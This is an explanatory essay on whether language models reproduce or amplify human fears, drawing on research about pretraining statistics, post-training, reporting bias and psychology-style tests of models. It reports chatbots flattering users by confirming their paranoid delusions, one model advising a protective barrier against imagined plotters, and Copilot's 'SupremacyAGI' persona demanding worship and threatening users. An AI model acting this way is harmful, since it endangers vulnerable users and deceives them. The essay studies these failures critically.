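# Why language models reproduce human fears, and whether they amplify them

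## What would it mean to mirror a fear, and what to amplify it?

Large language models are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. They learn to do this from a very large collection of human writing, which includes a great deal of worry, suspicion and catastrophe. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Some chatbots have agreed with users' paranoid beliefs, written as if in despair over a sum they could not solve, or threatened users. The models may only be reproducing the fear in the text they learned from, they may be adding to it, or the behaviour may come mostly from later training for users' approval. We cannot settle this without first choosing a baseline against which to measure amplification.

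Suppose a user writes that the neighbours are watching the house and noting down when the lights go out. A chatbot can reassure the user that the neighbours are probably not interested, ask what the user has seen, agree that the watching is real, or escalate by suggesting that the neighbours pass their notes to someone else. Escalation looks like amplification, but researchers disagree about whether a chatbot should contradict the fear. Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, worked with psychologists and psychiatrists on seven yes-or-no criteria for replies to people with psychosis, a loss of contact with reality that can include fixed false beliefs (delusions). A reply fails if it validates the delusion or builds on it. It also fails if it challenges the delusion or asks for more detail, since either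 can strengthen the belief by pushing the user to justify it. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, sort replies into eight categories and count pushback as a good thing. The reply "I doubt that your neighbours are recording you" would therefore fail under the first scheme and be rated favourably under the second.

Reassurance may also keep some users' fears alive. For example, one of the test personas in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) keeps asking the chatbot to say that no one is watching, and avoids evidence, other explanations and offers of help. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* describes a safer pattern, in which the chatbot acknowledges the distress, offers other explanations without endorsing the belief, and encourages the user to seek human help.

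The rubrics do agree on which replies are worst. When Reese's team gave Meta's Llama model a message from someone who saw green shadows plotting murder, the model advised the user to put up a protective barrier, physical or metaphysical. A reply to the neighbours message can therefore be called fearful if it treats the danger as real or adds to it. Even that is hard to score. Agreement between a jury of three language models and the human raters was only 0.34 on whether a reply embellished a delusion (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), compared with 0.97 on whether it left out a referral to professional help.

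A user who says the neighbours are watching may be right, and the chatbot cannot check. Such a message is usually not a symptom, though it sometimes is. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or 560,000 people, show signs of psychosis or mania, although *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* cautions that the figures come from automated analysis that has not been peer reviewed. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes an experiment by Yeung and colleagues in which models were especially prone to reinforce delusions that simulated users only hinted at.

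### Base models and instruct models

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a chatbot, the model learns from a vast body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The result is a base model, which Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* describes as an autocomplete with no default personality that mimics the author of whatever text it receives. A person who asks a base model for the capital of France may get back more questions about capitals, because lists of such questions are common on the web. A base model that receives the neighbours message may continue it as a thriller, a forum thread or a letter to the council, depending on which the wording suggests. Frightened text tends to continue as frightened text, so a model that learns to predict text also learns to reproduce human fear.

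Post-training, which covers everything after pretraining, turns the base model into an assistant. For InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI first trained the model on chat sessions that people had written. It then hired 40 contractors to rank alternative replies, and used the rankings to reward the kind of reply the contractors preferred. The result is called an instruct model, which is the kind the public uses. Rewards make some replies more likely and others less likely. Where the rewards give no guidance, the model falls back on behaviour from pretraining, which is called its pretraining prior.

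### Amplified against what?

Research on image models was the first to face the problem of the missing baseline. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) traces the term "bias amplification" to work by Zhao and colleagues, and explains that a model that treats men and women unequally amplifies bias only if its rates differ from those in its training data. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) adds that a model can also dampen the bias in its training data, and warns that a model can be biased without amplifying bias. The warning applies equally to fear, because a chatbot that matched the fears on a conspiracy forum would not be amplifying them.

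*The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) showed how much measured amplification depends on the choice of baseline. It examined Stable Diffusion, a program that draws pictures from written descriptions. Women made up 25% of the engineers in the program's training pictures but only 10% of the engineers it drew. The researchers measured bias as distance from an even split, so it appeared to grow by 15 points, from 25 to 40. But many training captions mention gender, and do so more often when it is the unexpected one ("female mechanic"), while the researchers' prompts never did. Among training pictures whose captions left gender out, 10% of the engineers were women, the same share as in the generated pictures. Across 62 occupations, average amplification fell from 12.57 points to 4.35 when the researchers used training pictures whose captions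 were more like the prompts.

The same mistake is possible with the neighbours message. Counting fearful passages across all the training text, including recipes and computer code, will give a low rate, and almost any chatbot will look like an amplifier next to that rate. The fair comparison is with the source distribution, meaning how often a fearful reply follows *that kind of message* in the training text.

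Researchers could also reasonably choose a baseline other than training text. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) used the test data as the baseline for an image classifier, to separate the model's effect from that of its training data. Four baselines matter for fear, and each suits a different question.

A model's output can be compared with its training text, to test whether it expresses more fear than the text did, or with what people say in the same situation, to test whether a user would do better to ask a person. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) made the second kind of comparison for requests for personal advice, and found that models endorsed users' actions 47% more often on average than people did. Those people were newspaper advice columnists and the writers of top-voted replies on Reddit, who may endorse actions less often than the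 average friend would.

For the user, the most important baseline is their own last message, because comparing the reply with it shows whether the reply has made the fear larger. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent fifteen models the same thirty messages from a simulated user sliding into psychosis. They measured what they call entrainment, which is how close each answer is in meaning to that day's message, minus its average closeness to the other days' messages. The subtraction removes similarity that comes only from staying on the same general subject. Entrainment can show that a model is following the user closely, but it is a poorer guide to whether the model has gone further than the user. A rebuttal that stays close to the user's wording could also score high.

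The remaining baseline is the base model, which isolates the effect of post-training. The comparison is awkward because a base model has not learned to hold a conversation, so Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, gave base and instruct models the same half-written replies to finish. When the replies were to number puzzles and began calmly, the instruct version of Google's Gemma wrote strongly frustrated text in 6% of continuations, compared with 2% for its base model.

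With a baseline fixed, amplification becomes a simple ratio:

*amplification = rate of fearful output from the model ÷ rate of fearful output in the baseline*

The model amplifies a fear if the ratio is above 1, mirrors it if the ratio is near 1, and dampens it if the ratio is below 1. Gemma's ratio in the test above is 3. An invented example shows how much the ratio can vary. Suppose 100 users send messages about their neighbours, and an instruct model treats the danger as real in 12 of its 100 replies.

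| Baseline (all figures invented) | Share that treats the danger as real | Ratio for the model's 12% |
|---|---|---|
| Training text that follows similar messages | 30% | 0.4 |
| People who answer the same messages | 6% | 2.0 |
| The users' own messages | 40% | 0.3 |
| The base model, finishing the same conversations | 24% | 0.5 |

A critic could truthfully write that the chatbot doubles the fear a user would meet among people, and the developer could truthfully reply that post-training had halved it. The overall ratio of 0.3 against the users' own messages can also hide amplification. Sixty of the hundred users were only wondering whether anyone was watching. If 8 of the 12 fearful replies went to them, the model introduced fear into 8 conversations where the user had expressed none. This baseline therefore requires comparing each reply with the message that prompted it.

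Ratios have weaknesses too. They don't reflect how strongly a text expresses an emotion unless researchers grade the text and count only scores that reach a threshold. Soligo and colleagues did this by scoring frustration from 0 to 10 and counting scores of 5 or more. Ratios also become very large when the baseline is tiny. And people easily confuse them with odds ratios, which are much higher when the outcome is common. For example, if clinicians faulted 60% of one set of replies and 5% of another, the rate would be 12 times as high and the odds 28.5 times as high.

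One of the best-known findings in the field comes from Shen and colleagues, whose data appear as *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*. They wrote 79 messages with signs of psychosis and 79 matched messages without them, and sent each to three versions of ChatGPT. Clinicians rated the replies without knowing which version had produced them. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the chatbot told a woman who suspected a clone had replaced her husband, "Maybe I can help you spot the clues". A woman who suspected an affair got plain sympathy. For the free version, Dolan (2026), in *ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately*, gives an odds ratio of almost 26, while The Washington Times gives 43. Both figures are large, but neither is an amplification ratio in any of the four senses, because they compare ChatGPT's replies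 to psychotic messages with its replies to ordinary ones. They show that the replies get worse when the message is psychotic, but not whether a stranger on a forum would have done better.

### What counts as fearful output

In the neighbours case, the model repeats a human fear. This may be a fear of disease, surveillance, crime or betrayal, or a fear of AI when the model merely discusses it. Choi and Babcock, in *American Paranoia*, read articles on AI from Fox News and *The New York Times* and found the same paranoid style in both, with recurring dread of surveillance, loss of control and an enemy that outsmarts people. They used ChatGPT to pick out the article writers' fears, so their keyword list is weak evidence about the articles, though the themes are familiar. A model that has learned from such coverage can repeat its alarm about AI in the same way that it repeats alarm about a lump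 or a cough.

In distress-like output, by contrast, the model writes as if it were itself in trouble, even when there is no outside threat. After repeated rejections of its answers to an impossible puzzle, Gemma produced lines such as "I give up and cannot find the right arrangement", and at the extreme its output became capitals and rows of sad faces. Soligo and colleagues define distress only by such expressions. They note that some negative language may suit a hostile exchange, so the right amount is not necessarily zero.

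A model can also act out what people fear of AI. In February 2024 users found that a prompt about "SupremacyAGI" led Microsoft's Copilot to demand worship and threaten torture and death. Those replies expressed no fear and resembled the lines of a villain in a frightening story. Understanding AI points out that whether a model is only playing a part matters much less once the part includes harmful actions. Evidence about one of these behaviours does not carry over to the others, since a model might discuss surveillance calmly and still sound distressed over arithmetic.

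None of this output shows that a model feels anything. Researchers at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, found 171 internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that influence what the model writes, which they call "functional emotions". *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) stresses that the researchers do not claim Claude feels them. Text is a questionable measure even of internal states that involve no feeling. In the experiments of *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026), rejection moved every indicator towards distress, but where the effect was largest depended on the indicator. Further training that included calmly narrated solutions reduced the rise in judged frustration by 1.78 points. If a developer can lower a model's apparent distress by training it to write more calmly, its tone alone cannot show its internal state.

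### Three accounts of the cause

The simplest account is that models mirror their training text. A model that has learned to predict human writing should produce fearful continuations about as often as people wrote them, so the ratio of its rate to the rate in well-matched training text should be near 1. Base models that learned from broadly similar text should also behave alike, and the three that Soligo and colleagues tested did show broadly similar levels of distress. The image research also gives this account some support, because most of the apparent excess there came from a careless comparison.

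A rival account holds that models amplify the fear in their training text. If so, the ratio should stay above 1 after careful matching. For gender, Seshadri and colleagues still found an average excess of 4.35 points in a like-for-like comparison. Amplification could happen because each alarmed sentence a model writes becomes part of the text it continues, which makes another alarmed sentence more likely. If better matching kept shrinking the excess towards zero, this account would be much weaker.

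The third account emphasises rewards. Approval optimisation trains a model towards replies that users or raters say they like, and engagement optimisation trains or selects it for how long people stay or how often they return. Either could favour a chatbot that agrees with a user's fears about the neighbours. Kirgis and colleagues hold that people-pleasing and sycophancy, which means flattering or agreeing with the user at the expense of truth, "stem directly" from post-training. If so, agreement with users' fears should rise between the base model and the instruct model, and should change when a developer changes the rewards. A rise after post-training would not be enough to confirm this account, because post-training includes much besides approval optimisation. Gemma's replies expressed more distress after post-training, while those of two other models, Qwen and OLMo, expressed less, and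 users or raters seem unlikely to have preferred despairing replies about fractions.

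## How does predicting human text teach a model human fears?

The claim that language models mirror human fears rests on the mathematics of pretraining. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then computes a penalty, which is larger when the model gave a lower probability to the token the writer used. The average penalty over the training text is the cross-entropy loss. Training repeatedly adjusts the model to lower this loss, without any step that deals specifically with fear.

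In a given context, let *p(x)* be the share of the training text that continues with *x*, and let *q(x)* be the probability that the model gives to *x*. The loss in that context is then a sum of two quantities:

*loss = −Σ p(x) log q(x) = H(p) + D(p‖q)*

*H(p)* is the entropy of the text, which measures how unpredictable human writing is, and no model can lower it. *D(p‖q)* is the divergence between text and model, which is zero when their probabilities match in every context and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest when they match, and a model that achieved this would produce passages expressing fear exactly as often as people wrote them.

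Take the neighbours message again, with the invented figure that 30% of the passages that follow such messages in the training text treat the danger as real. Three models might give a fearful continuation these probabilities:

| Model's probability of a fearful continuation | Entropy of the text (bits) | Divergence (bits) | Loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.88 | 0.22 | 1.10 |
| 30% | 0.88 | 0 | 0.88 |
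| 60% | 0.88 | 0.27 | 1.15 |

Training would push the calm model to predict more fear and the alarmist model to predict less. A model that gave fearful continuations zero probability would incur an infinite penalty the first time one appeared in training, so pretraining on frightened text always produces a model that can write it. The same holds for real models, which predict tokens rather than whole passages, because the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

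Because a model's loss depends on its predictions in every context, pretraining rewards it for using any cue that separates frightened writing from calm writing. Suppose that a sentence about the neighbours and the lights appears equally often in thrillers and in letters to the council, and that real danger follows in 80% of the thrillers and 5% of the letters. A model that gave danger a probability of 42.5% everywhere would have an average loss of 0.98 bits, compared with 0.50 bits for a model that gave it 80% in thrillers and 5% in letters.

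No real model matches its training distribution exactly, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* would take a prohibitive amount of text. Real models generalise to fill the gaps, so they write things that nobody wrote. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, we should expect a base model to invent at least 20% of the birthdays it gives. A base model could likewise raise a false alarm about an obscure drug that no writer had worried about. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, found no such statistical pressure for facts that tend to appear more than once. People write about common fears constantly, so this kind of error should matter most for rare ones.

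Good predictors tend to be calibrated, which means roughly that things they rate as 30% likely happen about 30% of the time, but this is weak evidence that a model accurately reproduces the fear in human text. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model with no knowledge of the language could pass their calibration test by giving every string the same probability. The mathematics shows what training pushes a model toward, but not how far a particular model still has to go or whether its remaining error is toward too much fear or too little.

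The method for turning a model's probabilities into text can also change how often fears appear, even when the model stays the same. If a program draws each token at random according to those probabilities, fearful continuations appear at the rate the probabilities give. If it always picks the most likely token, it can remove less likely fears and make more likely ones appear every time. For example, when a reply depends on a single yes or no ("Are they watching me?"), a 30% chance of "yes" becomes 0% and a 60% chance becomes 100%.

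### Fears in the statistics of words

If this argument is right, a system trained only on which words occur near each other should learn what people fear, even though nobody labels anything as frightening. Researchers tested this with word vectors before chatbots existed. A word vector is a list of a few hundred numbers that represents a word, computed from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors.

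*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) used word vectors computed from web text to measure how much closer each word was to a set of pleasant words than to a set of unpleasant ones. Flowers scored as more pleasant than insects, with an effect size of 1.50 out of a possible 2, and musical instruments as more pleasant than weapons, with 1.53. Psychologists had found the same preferences by timing how fast people sort words into groups. However, unpleasantness is a broader category than fear, and someone may find a cockroach unpleasant without being afraid of it.

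*Predicting Risk Perception* (Bhatia, 2019) fitted a statistical model to predict people's risk ratings of hazards from the hazards' word vectors. The model could also predict ratings for hazards it had not been fitted to. In a preregistered follow-up, *Distributional semantic representations predict high-level human judgment in seven diverse behavioral domains* (Richie, Zou and Bhatia, 2019), 49 people rated 200 sources of risk for dread and for how unknown they were. Other groups rated things such as the nutritional value of foods and the competence of famous people. The word vectors came from a small model trained on Google News articles to predict the words around a given word, a task similar to a language model's. When the researchers held back each item in turn and predicted its rating from its vector, predictions and ratings correlated at 0.77 on average across fourteen kinds of judgement.

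To get that result, the researchers first had to show their statistical model the ratings of the other items. When they skipped that step and only measured whether an item's vector was nearer to words for the high or the low end of the scale, the average correlation fell to 0.30. Word statistics evidently contain enough information to recover what people dread, but a model has to learn how to extract it. Training a language model to predict text favors learning this, because people's dread of a thing helps predict what they will write about it next, but the vector studies do not show that language models succeed in learning it.

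Hussain, Mata and Wulff (*Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, 2024) repeated the exercise with 1,004 risks, including vaccination, nuclear energy and artificial intelligence. Vectors from text accounted for up to about 72% of the differences between the risks' average ratings. Vectors from free associations, in which people say the first words a cue brings to mind, accounted for 74.9%, though they came from about 100,000 times less material. Combining the two raised the figure to about 79%, because the associations held information about how people see danger that the text lacked. People seem to think of some of their fears more readily than they write about them.

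These studies concern single words, but *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested whether models repeat mistaken human beliefs when they answer questions in sentences. It used 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly, and looked for "imitative falsehoods", which are false answers that the training text makes likely. GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, said that the US government caused the 9/11 attacks. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 said that a mirror is a piece of glass, while the largest said that you would have seven years of bad luck. The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant.

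Larger models were generally less truthful. The largest model in one family was 17% less truthful than a version 60 times smaller. If poor prediction had caused the false answers, the larger models should have given fewer of them, because they predict text better. To test whether the phrasing of the questions was confusing the large models, the researchers also wrote plain factual questions worded the same way. The larger models did better on those. Both results fit the idea that models reproduce the errors in their training text more faithfully as they get better at predicting it.

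*TruthfulQA* does not show whether those models exaggerated human error, though. It discarded questions that GPT-3 consistently got right, so the failure rate is far higher than it would be on an ordinary set of questions. The human answers came from one careful person with internet access, who does not represent the people who wrote the training text. The program also always chose GPT-3's most likely next token, so we can't tell whether the answer about seven years of bad luck was nearly certain or only slightly more likely than another answer.

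The scores are outdated because the main models tested are from 2021 or earlier, and most had no post-training to make them truthful. In a survey of later work, Kalai and colleagues report that several post-training methods have led models to repeat fewer conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. A developer can therefore teach a model not to volunteer a false belief that it learned in pretraining. This is compatible with the mirror argument, which is only about the effects of pretraining.

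### How a model works out who is writing

A model has no direct information about who wrote the text it is continuing, but it predicts the text better if it uses clues in the wording. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from Anthropic, argues that good prediction requires a model to simulate writers and characters, including their goals, style and temperament. In one example, the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 helps to complete a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David for a reference, not knowing that he wants the same job, and he writes her a lukewarm one. To continue such a story sensibly, a model has to keep track of what Linda knows, what David wants and what kind of author would be telling the story.

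The inference can be written as a sum over the possible writers:

*P(next words | text) = Σ P(writer | text) × P(next words | writer, text)*

An example with invented numbers shows how one sentence can make a model expect a fearful continuation. Suppose that 10% of people who write about their neighbours online are frightened and 90% are annoyed. Frightened writers go on to describe a threat 70% of the time, and annoyed writers 5% of the time, so a good predictor initially gives a threat a probability of 11.5%. The next sentence then mentions that the neighbours signal to each other with the porch light. If 20% of frightened writers would include such a sentence, but only 1% of annoyed writers would, the probability that the writer is frightened rises from 10% to 69%, and the probability of a threat rises to about 50%.

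One strange sentence has more than quadrupled the expected fear, but the model has added nothing to the human pattern, because people who write such sentences do go on to express that much fear. An observer would mistake this for escalation unless they compared it with the training text.

The same reasoning applies to the feedback from one alarmed sentence to the next. Alarm clusters in human letters too, and a perfect predictor would reproduce this clustering. Over many letters, it would write the same proportion of frightened ones as people do, each frightened more or less throughout. The feedback would raise the overall rate of alarm only if each alarmed sentence increased the model's predicted chance of further alarm by more than the training text warrants. An imperfect model may well make this error, which could then compound from one sentence to the next, but whether this happens has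 to be measured.

In a chatbot, software lays the conversation out as a dialogue, and the model continues the assistant's part rather than the user's. Its response to a frightened message therefore depends on how people reply to such messages, and those replies may be quite unlike the messages themselves. A nurse on an advice line sounds calm, so a model that has inferred it is continuing the nurse's side of the call should sound calm too. On a forum where everyone suspects the neighbours, the most likely reply expresses more suspicion. Marks and colleagues describe how developers can turn a base model into a rudimentary assistant by placing fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question. The model still only predicts text, but the samples make a helpful reply the most probable continuation.

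Marks and colleagues think post-training works similarly, refining the assistant's character rather than replacing prediction. They use this to explain why assistants sometimes write emotionally. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, has produced expressions of panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did. They know of nothing in the post-training of Anthropic's Claude that would directly reward emotional language, and they note that some of Gemini's outbursts seem to have hurt its play. They conclude that the model probably predicts how a human in the assistant's position would react. This is plausible, but it rests partly on ruling out other explanations, and training can reward a habit unintentionally. The essay leaves open how much of an assistant's behaviour the character explains.

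### Written text is not a fair sample of life

A model that reproduced its training text perfectly might still give a distorted picture of people. *AI Learns Language from Skewed Sources*, an essay on the security writer Bruce Schneier's website, points out that models learn almost nothing from unscripted conversation, which makes up most human speech. People are also crueller online than face to face, and a forum quarrel stays on record for years without the phone call that ended it. Film and television scripts hardly correct this, since police dramas alone fill a quarter of prime-time programming. The essay compares this with the Latin texts that survive. Cicero wrote a tenth of all surviving Latin, and his works contain 70% of the remaining uses of the word "republic", so his preoccupation with the republic now looks like his whole society's.

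Writers tend to mention what is unusual and leave out what everyone takes for granted, which linguists call reporting bias. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) explains that text therefore overrepresents unlikely events and underrepresents likely ones, and suggests this as a reason why models have trouble telling the two apart. Models do better with impossible events, which people rarely write about. Most things people fear, such as plane crashes and stranglers, are possible but rare, so they are the kind of event that models have trouble distinguishing from likely ones.

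The distortion can be large. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 people find a new mole and 10 of them have cancer. All 10 write about it online, and so do 50 of the other 990. One in six of the published stories then ends in cancer, although only one in a hundred of the people had it. A model that reproduced these stories in the same proportions would have an amplification ratio of 1 relative to its training text, but about 17 relative to the actual cancer rate.

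Researchers have tested whether models make reporting bias worse by studying colour, a much simpler subject than fear. Few people bother to write that a banana is yellow. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that language models' answers about colour followed the text more closely than they followed human perception. For objects with one typical colour, the models' answers were on average about 5% further from the truth than the text was. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues later found in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022) that very large models could overcome some kinds of reporting bias. Larger models had done worse on *TruthfulQA*, so increasing a model's size does not affect every distortion in the same way. A large model may be able to work out a banana's usual colour from scattered hints, but it is less clear that it could work out how many moles are harmless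 when the people with harmless moles never wrote about them.

There is also evidence that writing is not especially gloomy overall. *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias* (Dodds and colleagues, 2015) reported that people rated the common words of ten languages as more positive than negative on average, in sources that included books, news and social media. But the average positivity of words is weak evidence of what follows a sentence about being watched, like the one in the neighbours message, just as the number of happy holiday reviews on the web is weak evidence of the stories people tell about moles.

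The mirror argument still holds after this objection, but more narrowly. Pretraining pushes a model towards the fears that people write down, in the places where they write them, and these may be more frequent or more lurid than the fears people live with. If a user finds more alarm in a chatbot's answers than among friends, the cause could be what writers chose to write about before any training began.

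### Predicting fear without being afraid

Another objection is that although models learn to predict frightened people, this doesn't make the models anything like them. The fullest version is *Won’t LLMs be like the humans in the data they’re trained on?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It describes an actress who learns to predict every drunk in a certain bar, each as an individual. She could become very good at this without ever getting drunk. Getting drunk would even make her worse at it, since she might start to confuse one drunk with another, so any training that rewarded accurate predictions would steer her away from it.

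One reply is that people do predict each other by feeling a little of what the other person feels. The supplement accepts this but argues that the method works only because human brains are similar enough for one to serve as a template for another. A language model starts without that similarity and has to predict millions of different people from scratch. The supplement also notes that someone reasoning about an uncertain event usually considers several possibilities at once, whereas acting out the event would commit them to one.

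This argument is about feelings, so it doesn't challenge the claim that models reproduce human fear in their writing. According to the supplement, an AI that predicts angry Alice well enough can also imitate her. Someone who has just read a model's claim that the neighbours pass notes to someone else is no better off if the model was only imitating fear.

Acting out panic can also make a model perform worse. Someone who panics during a game plays badly, so an accurate prediction of a panicking player includes bad moves. If a model takes on that role while controlling the game, its own play could get worse even if nothing in it resembles panic. This may be why Gemini reasoned less well during its outbursts over Pokémon, although something else, such as a hard stretch of the game, could have caused both the outbursts and the poor play.

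The objection is stronger as a warning against using a model's fearful text to predict its behavior. If that text came from a stable human-like temperament, an observer could watch the model in one setting and guess how it would behave in another, as with a nervous friend. If the model is closer to the actress, a change of role may remove the fear or bring out a kind that nobody had seen before. Marks and colleagues describe a similar disagreement about the system underneath the assistant's character. On one view it has its own aims and uses the character as a mask, and on the other it is like a simulation engine, with no aims beyond working out what the character would do. They do not claim to know which is right.

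## Do models express more fear than the people and texts they learned from?

Pretraining pushes a model towards the fears that people write down, but researchers have to measure how closely a real model matches them. They have asked people and models to retell the same stories, fill in the same questionnaires and continue the same headlines. Some models, mostly from 2022 and 2023, expressed more fear than the people did, but most expressed about as much or less.

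### Retelling a story

Psychologists use a laboratory version of the telephone game to study which parts of a story survive retelling. Each participant retells the previous participant's version. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, gave ChatGPT the material from five such experiments with people. They asked it to shorten a text, then to shorten the result twice more. They registered their predictions in advance and ran each chain five times.

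In one story, a girl flying to Australia experienced good events, such as a move to business class, and bad ones, such as a seat beside a man with a nasty cold. ChatGPT kept a larger share of the bad events than of the good ones, by about 12 percentage points. It also mostly resolved ambiguous details for the worse, such as whether a man who took an old woman's bag was helping her or robbing her.

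Another text described a new running shoe for a friend who was thinking of buying it. Some statements were about threats (the strap could cause sprained ankles), some were merely negative (the fabric might smell) and some were neutral. ChatGPT kept the threats more often than the rest, by an estimated 52 points. With the threats left out, it still kept negative statements slightly more often than neutral ones.

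People had shown the same preferences in the original experiments, so ChatGPT favours threats as people do. The design can't show that it favours them *more* than people do, because the statistical analysis compared threats with other content only in ChatGPT's retellings, and the human results came from earlier studies. It wouldn't be fair to compare effect sizes across the studies either, since people can lose a detail because they missed or forgot it, while ChatGPT had the whole text in front of it. A proper test would have people and the model shorten the same text under the same instructions, and then check whether the preference for threats differed between them.

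A summary that favors threats amplifies them relative to its source. Suppose a report on a pair of shoes contains ten threats and ten harmless facts, and a summary keeps six of the threats and one of the harmless facts. Threats have risen from half of the text to 86%, and someone who reads only the summary will think the shoes are more dangerous than the report suggested. But a human retelling the report would have done something similar, and a friend who wants to buy the shoes probably does need to hear about the risk to their ankles before the smell.

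The closest thing to evidence that models express more fear than people is a result about gossip. In the original experiment, people remembered gossip and other social information equally well, but ChatGPT kept more of the gossip, which was mostly negative. That result comes from one story and five chains, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

A much longer version of the game gave a different result. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed texts through chains of 100 retellings by Google's Gemini 3 Flash, with 100 chains for each condition, instructing the model at every step to share the important parts with the next AI agent. Emotional intensity fell along the chains, especially for morally charged negative emotions. Human readers found the final versions more credible and polished than the originals, but less moving.

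The two results are compatible, because the first counts which events survive and the second grades how emotionally the text describes them. A model could keep the sprained ankle but describe it more calmly. In another test, however, Ghafouri and Ferrara marked 26 details in a short news article and found that only about nine survived, with most of the losses in the first 20 steps. Names and places tended to last, while quotations and hedges disappeared early. Texts that began with different degrees of certainty also drifted towards a moderately confident tone. Hedges often keep a worry in proportion, so losing them could change how a fear comes across. "One resident thinks the neighbours may be watching" could come out of the chain sounding both calmer and more certain.

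### Anxiety questionnaires

Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues (2023), in *Inducing anxiety in large language models increases exploration and bias*, gave models a questionnaire that psychiatrists use to measure anxiety. It has 21 statements about lasting anxiety, such as "I feel agonized over my problems", each answered on a scale from 1 ("almost never") to 4 ("almost always"). The first version of the paper tested only GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022. The model's answers averaged 2.20, compared with 1.98 for 300 people recruited online. Its average barely changed when the researchers reworded the statements in case the model had memorised them.

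That finding did not hold for language models in general. A later version of the paper tested a wider set of models, but only six answered consistently enough to score. Bloom tended to give opposite answers to a statement and its rewording, and a model from MosaicML gave the same answer to everything. The six consistent models scored about the same as people on average, though GPT-3 and Falcon scored higher and Google's PaLM 2 scored lower.

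The researchers also tried to change the scores. Before giving GPT-3.5 the questionnaire, they had it write about 100 words on something that made it feel sad and anxious. The average rose to 2.53. It was 1.77 after a happy passage and 2.03 after a neutral one, such as an account of how the chocolate chip cookie was invented. The neutral passages removed most of the gap between GPT-3.5 and the human average. In a person, an anxiety score that depended this much on the topic of the preceding conversation would not suggest a lasting trait.

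Coda-Forno and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Ben-Zion and colleagues gave GPT-4 accounts of trauma based on real patients. GPT-4's anxiety scores rose sharply. Relaxation texts of a kind that clinicians use then lowered the scores, but not to their original level.

A good predictor of human text should score higher on an anxiety questionnaire after a frightening passage, since such a passage suggests that its writer is anxious. The increase would be amplification only if it were larger than a person's after the same passage. Coda-Forno and colleagues did not make that comparison, because they gave people the questionnaire without the passages.

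A person who answers "often" is summing up weeks of their own life, but a language model's score of 2.20 comes from predicting likely continuations of a document that contains a questionnaire. People who discuss their answers to anxiety questionnaires online may well be more anxious than average, just as people who write about a new mole are more likely to have cancer. A model could therefore score above the general population while accurately reproducing its training text. The researchers also set GPT-3.5 to give its most likely answer each time, which hides how close the other answers were in probability, as the same setting did in *TruthfulQA*.

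The scores go along with some changes in behaviour. In a game with two slot machines, GPT-3.5 switched between them more and won less after the anxious passages than after the happy ones. In four of the six consistent models, passages that were more anxiety-inducing led to more answers based on stereotypes, for instance about which of two people was bad with technology. This matters for anyone who uses such a model in a product or service, because frightened users write messages that show their fear. But the passages could have changed the questionnaire answers and the stereotyped answers separately, so the result doesn't show that the model's "anxiety" caused the bias.

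Other ratings of feelings are a poor guide to what a model does. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked models to rate how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 to +50. People doing the same task rate gains and losses of the same size about equally strongly, but eight of the nine post-trained models rated gains more strongly. Gemini 3 Flash put large gains at the top of the scale, but large losses only about halfway down. A base model also rated gains more strongly, which the researchers treat as preliminary evidence that post-training is not the only cause.

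If models generally exaggerated human dread, we might expect to see it with losses, but these ratings suggest the opposite. However, the pattern depended on how the models were asked. When the researchers put all the sums in a single prompt, it disappeared in one of the two models they tested this way and reversed in the other. It also largely disappeared when models had to choose between a gamble and a sure amount.

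### Fear of mathematics

Many people are anxious about mathematics, and researchers have looked for the same anxiety in models using word association, which depends less on a model describing itself. Abramski, Citraro and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive network science reveals bias in GPT-3, ChatGPT, and GPT-4*, asked models to give the first three words that came to mind for "math" and to rate each word from very negative to very positive. They repeated this at least 159 times to match an earlier study of 159 high-school students, and calculated the share of distinct words that were negative.

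| Source of the associations | Different words for "math" | Negative share | Ratio to students |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school students | 48 | 46% | 1 |
| GPT-3 | 30 | 61% | 1.3 |
| ChatGPT | 134 | 50% | 1.1 |
| GPT-4 | 149 | 10% | 0.2 |

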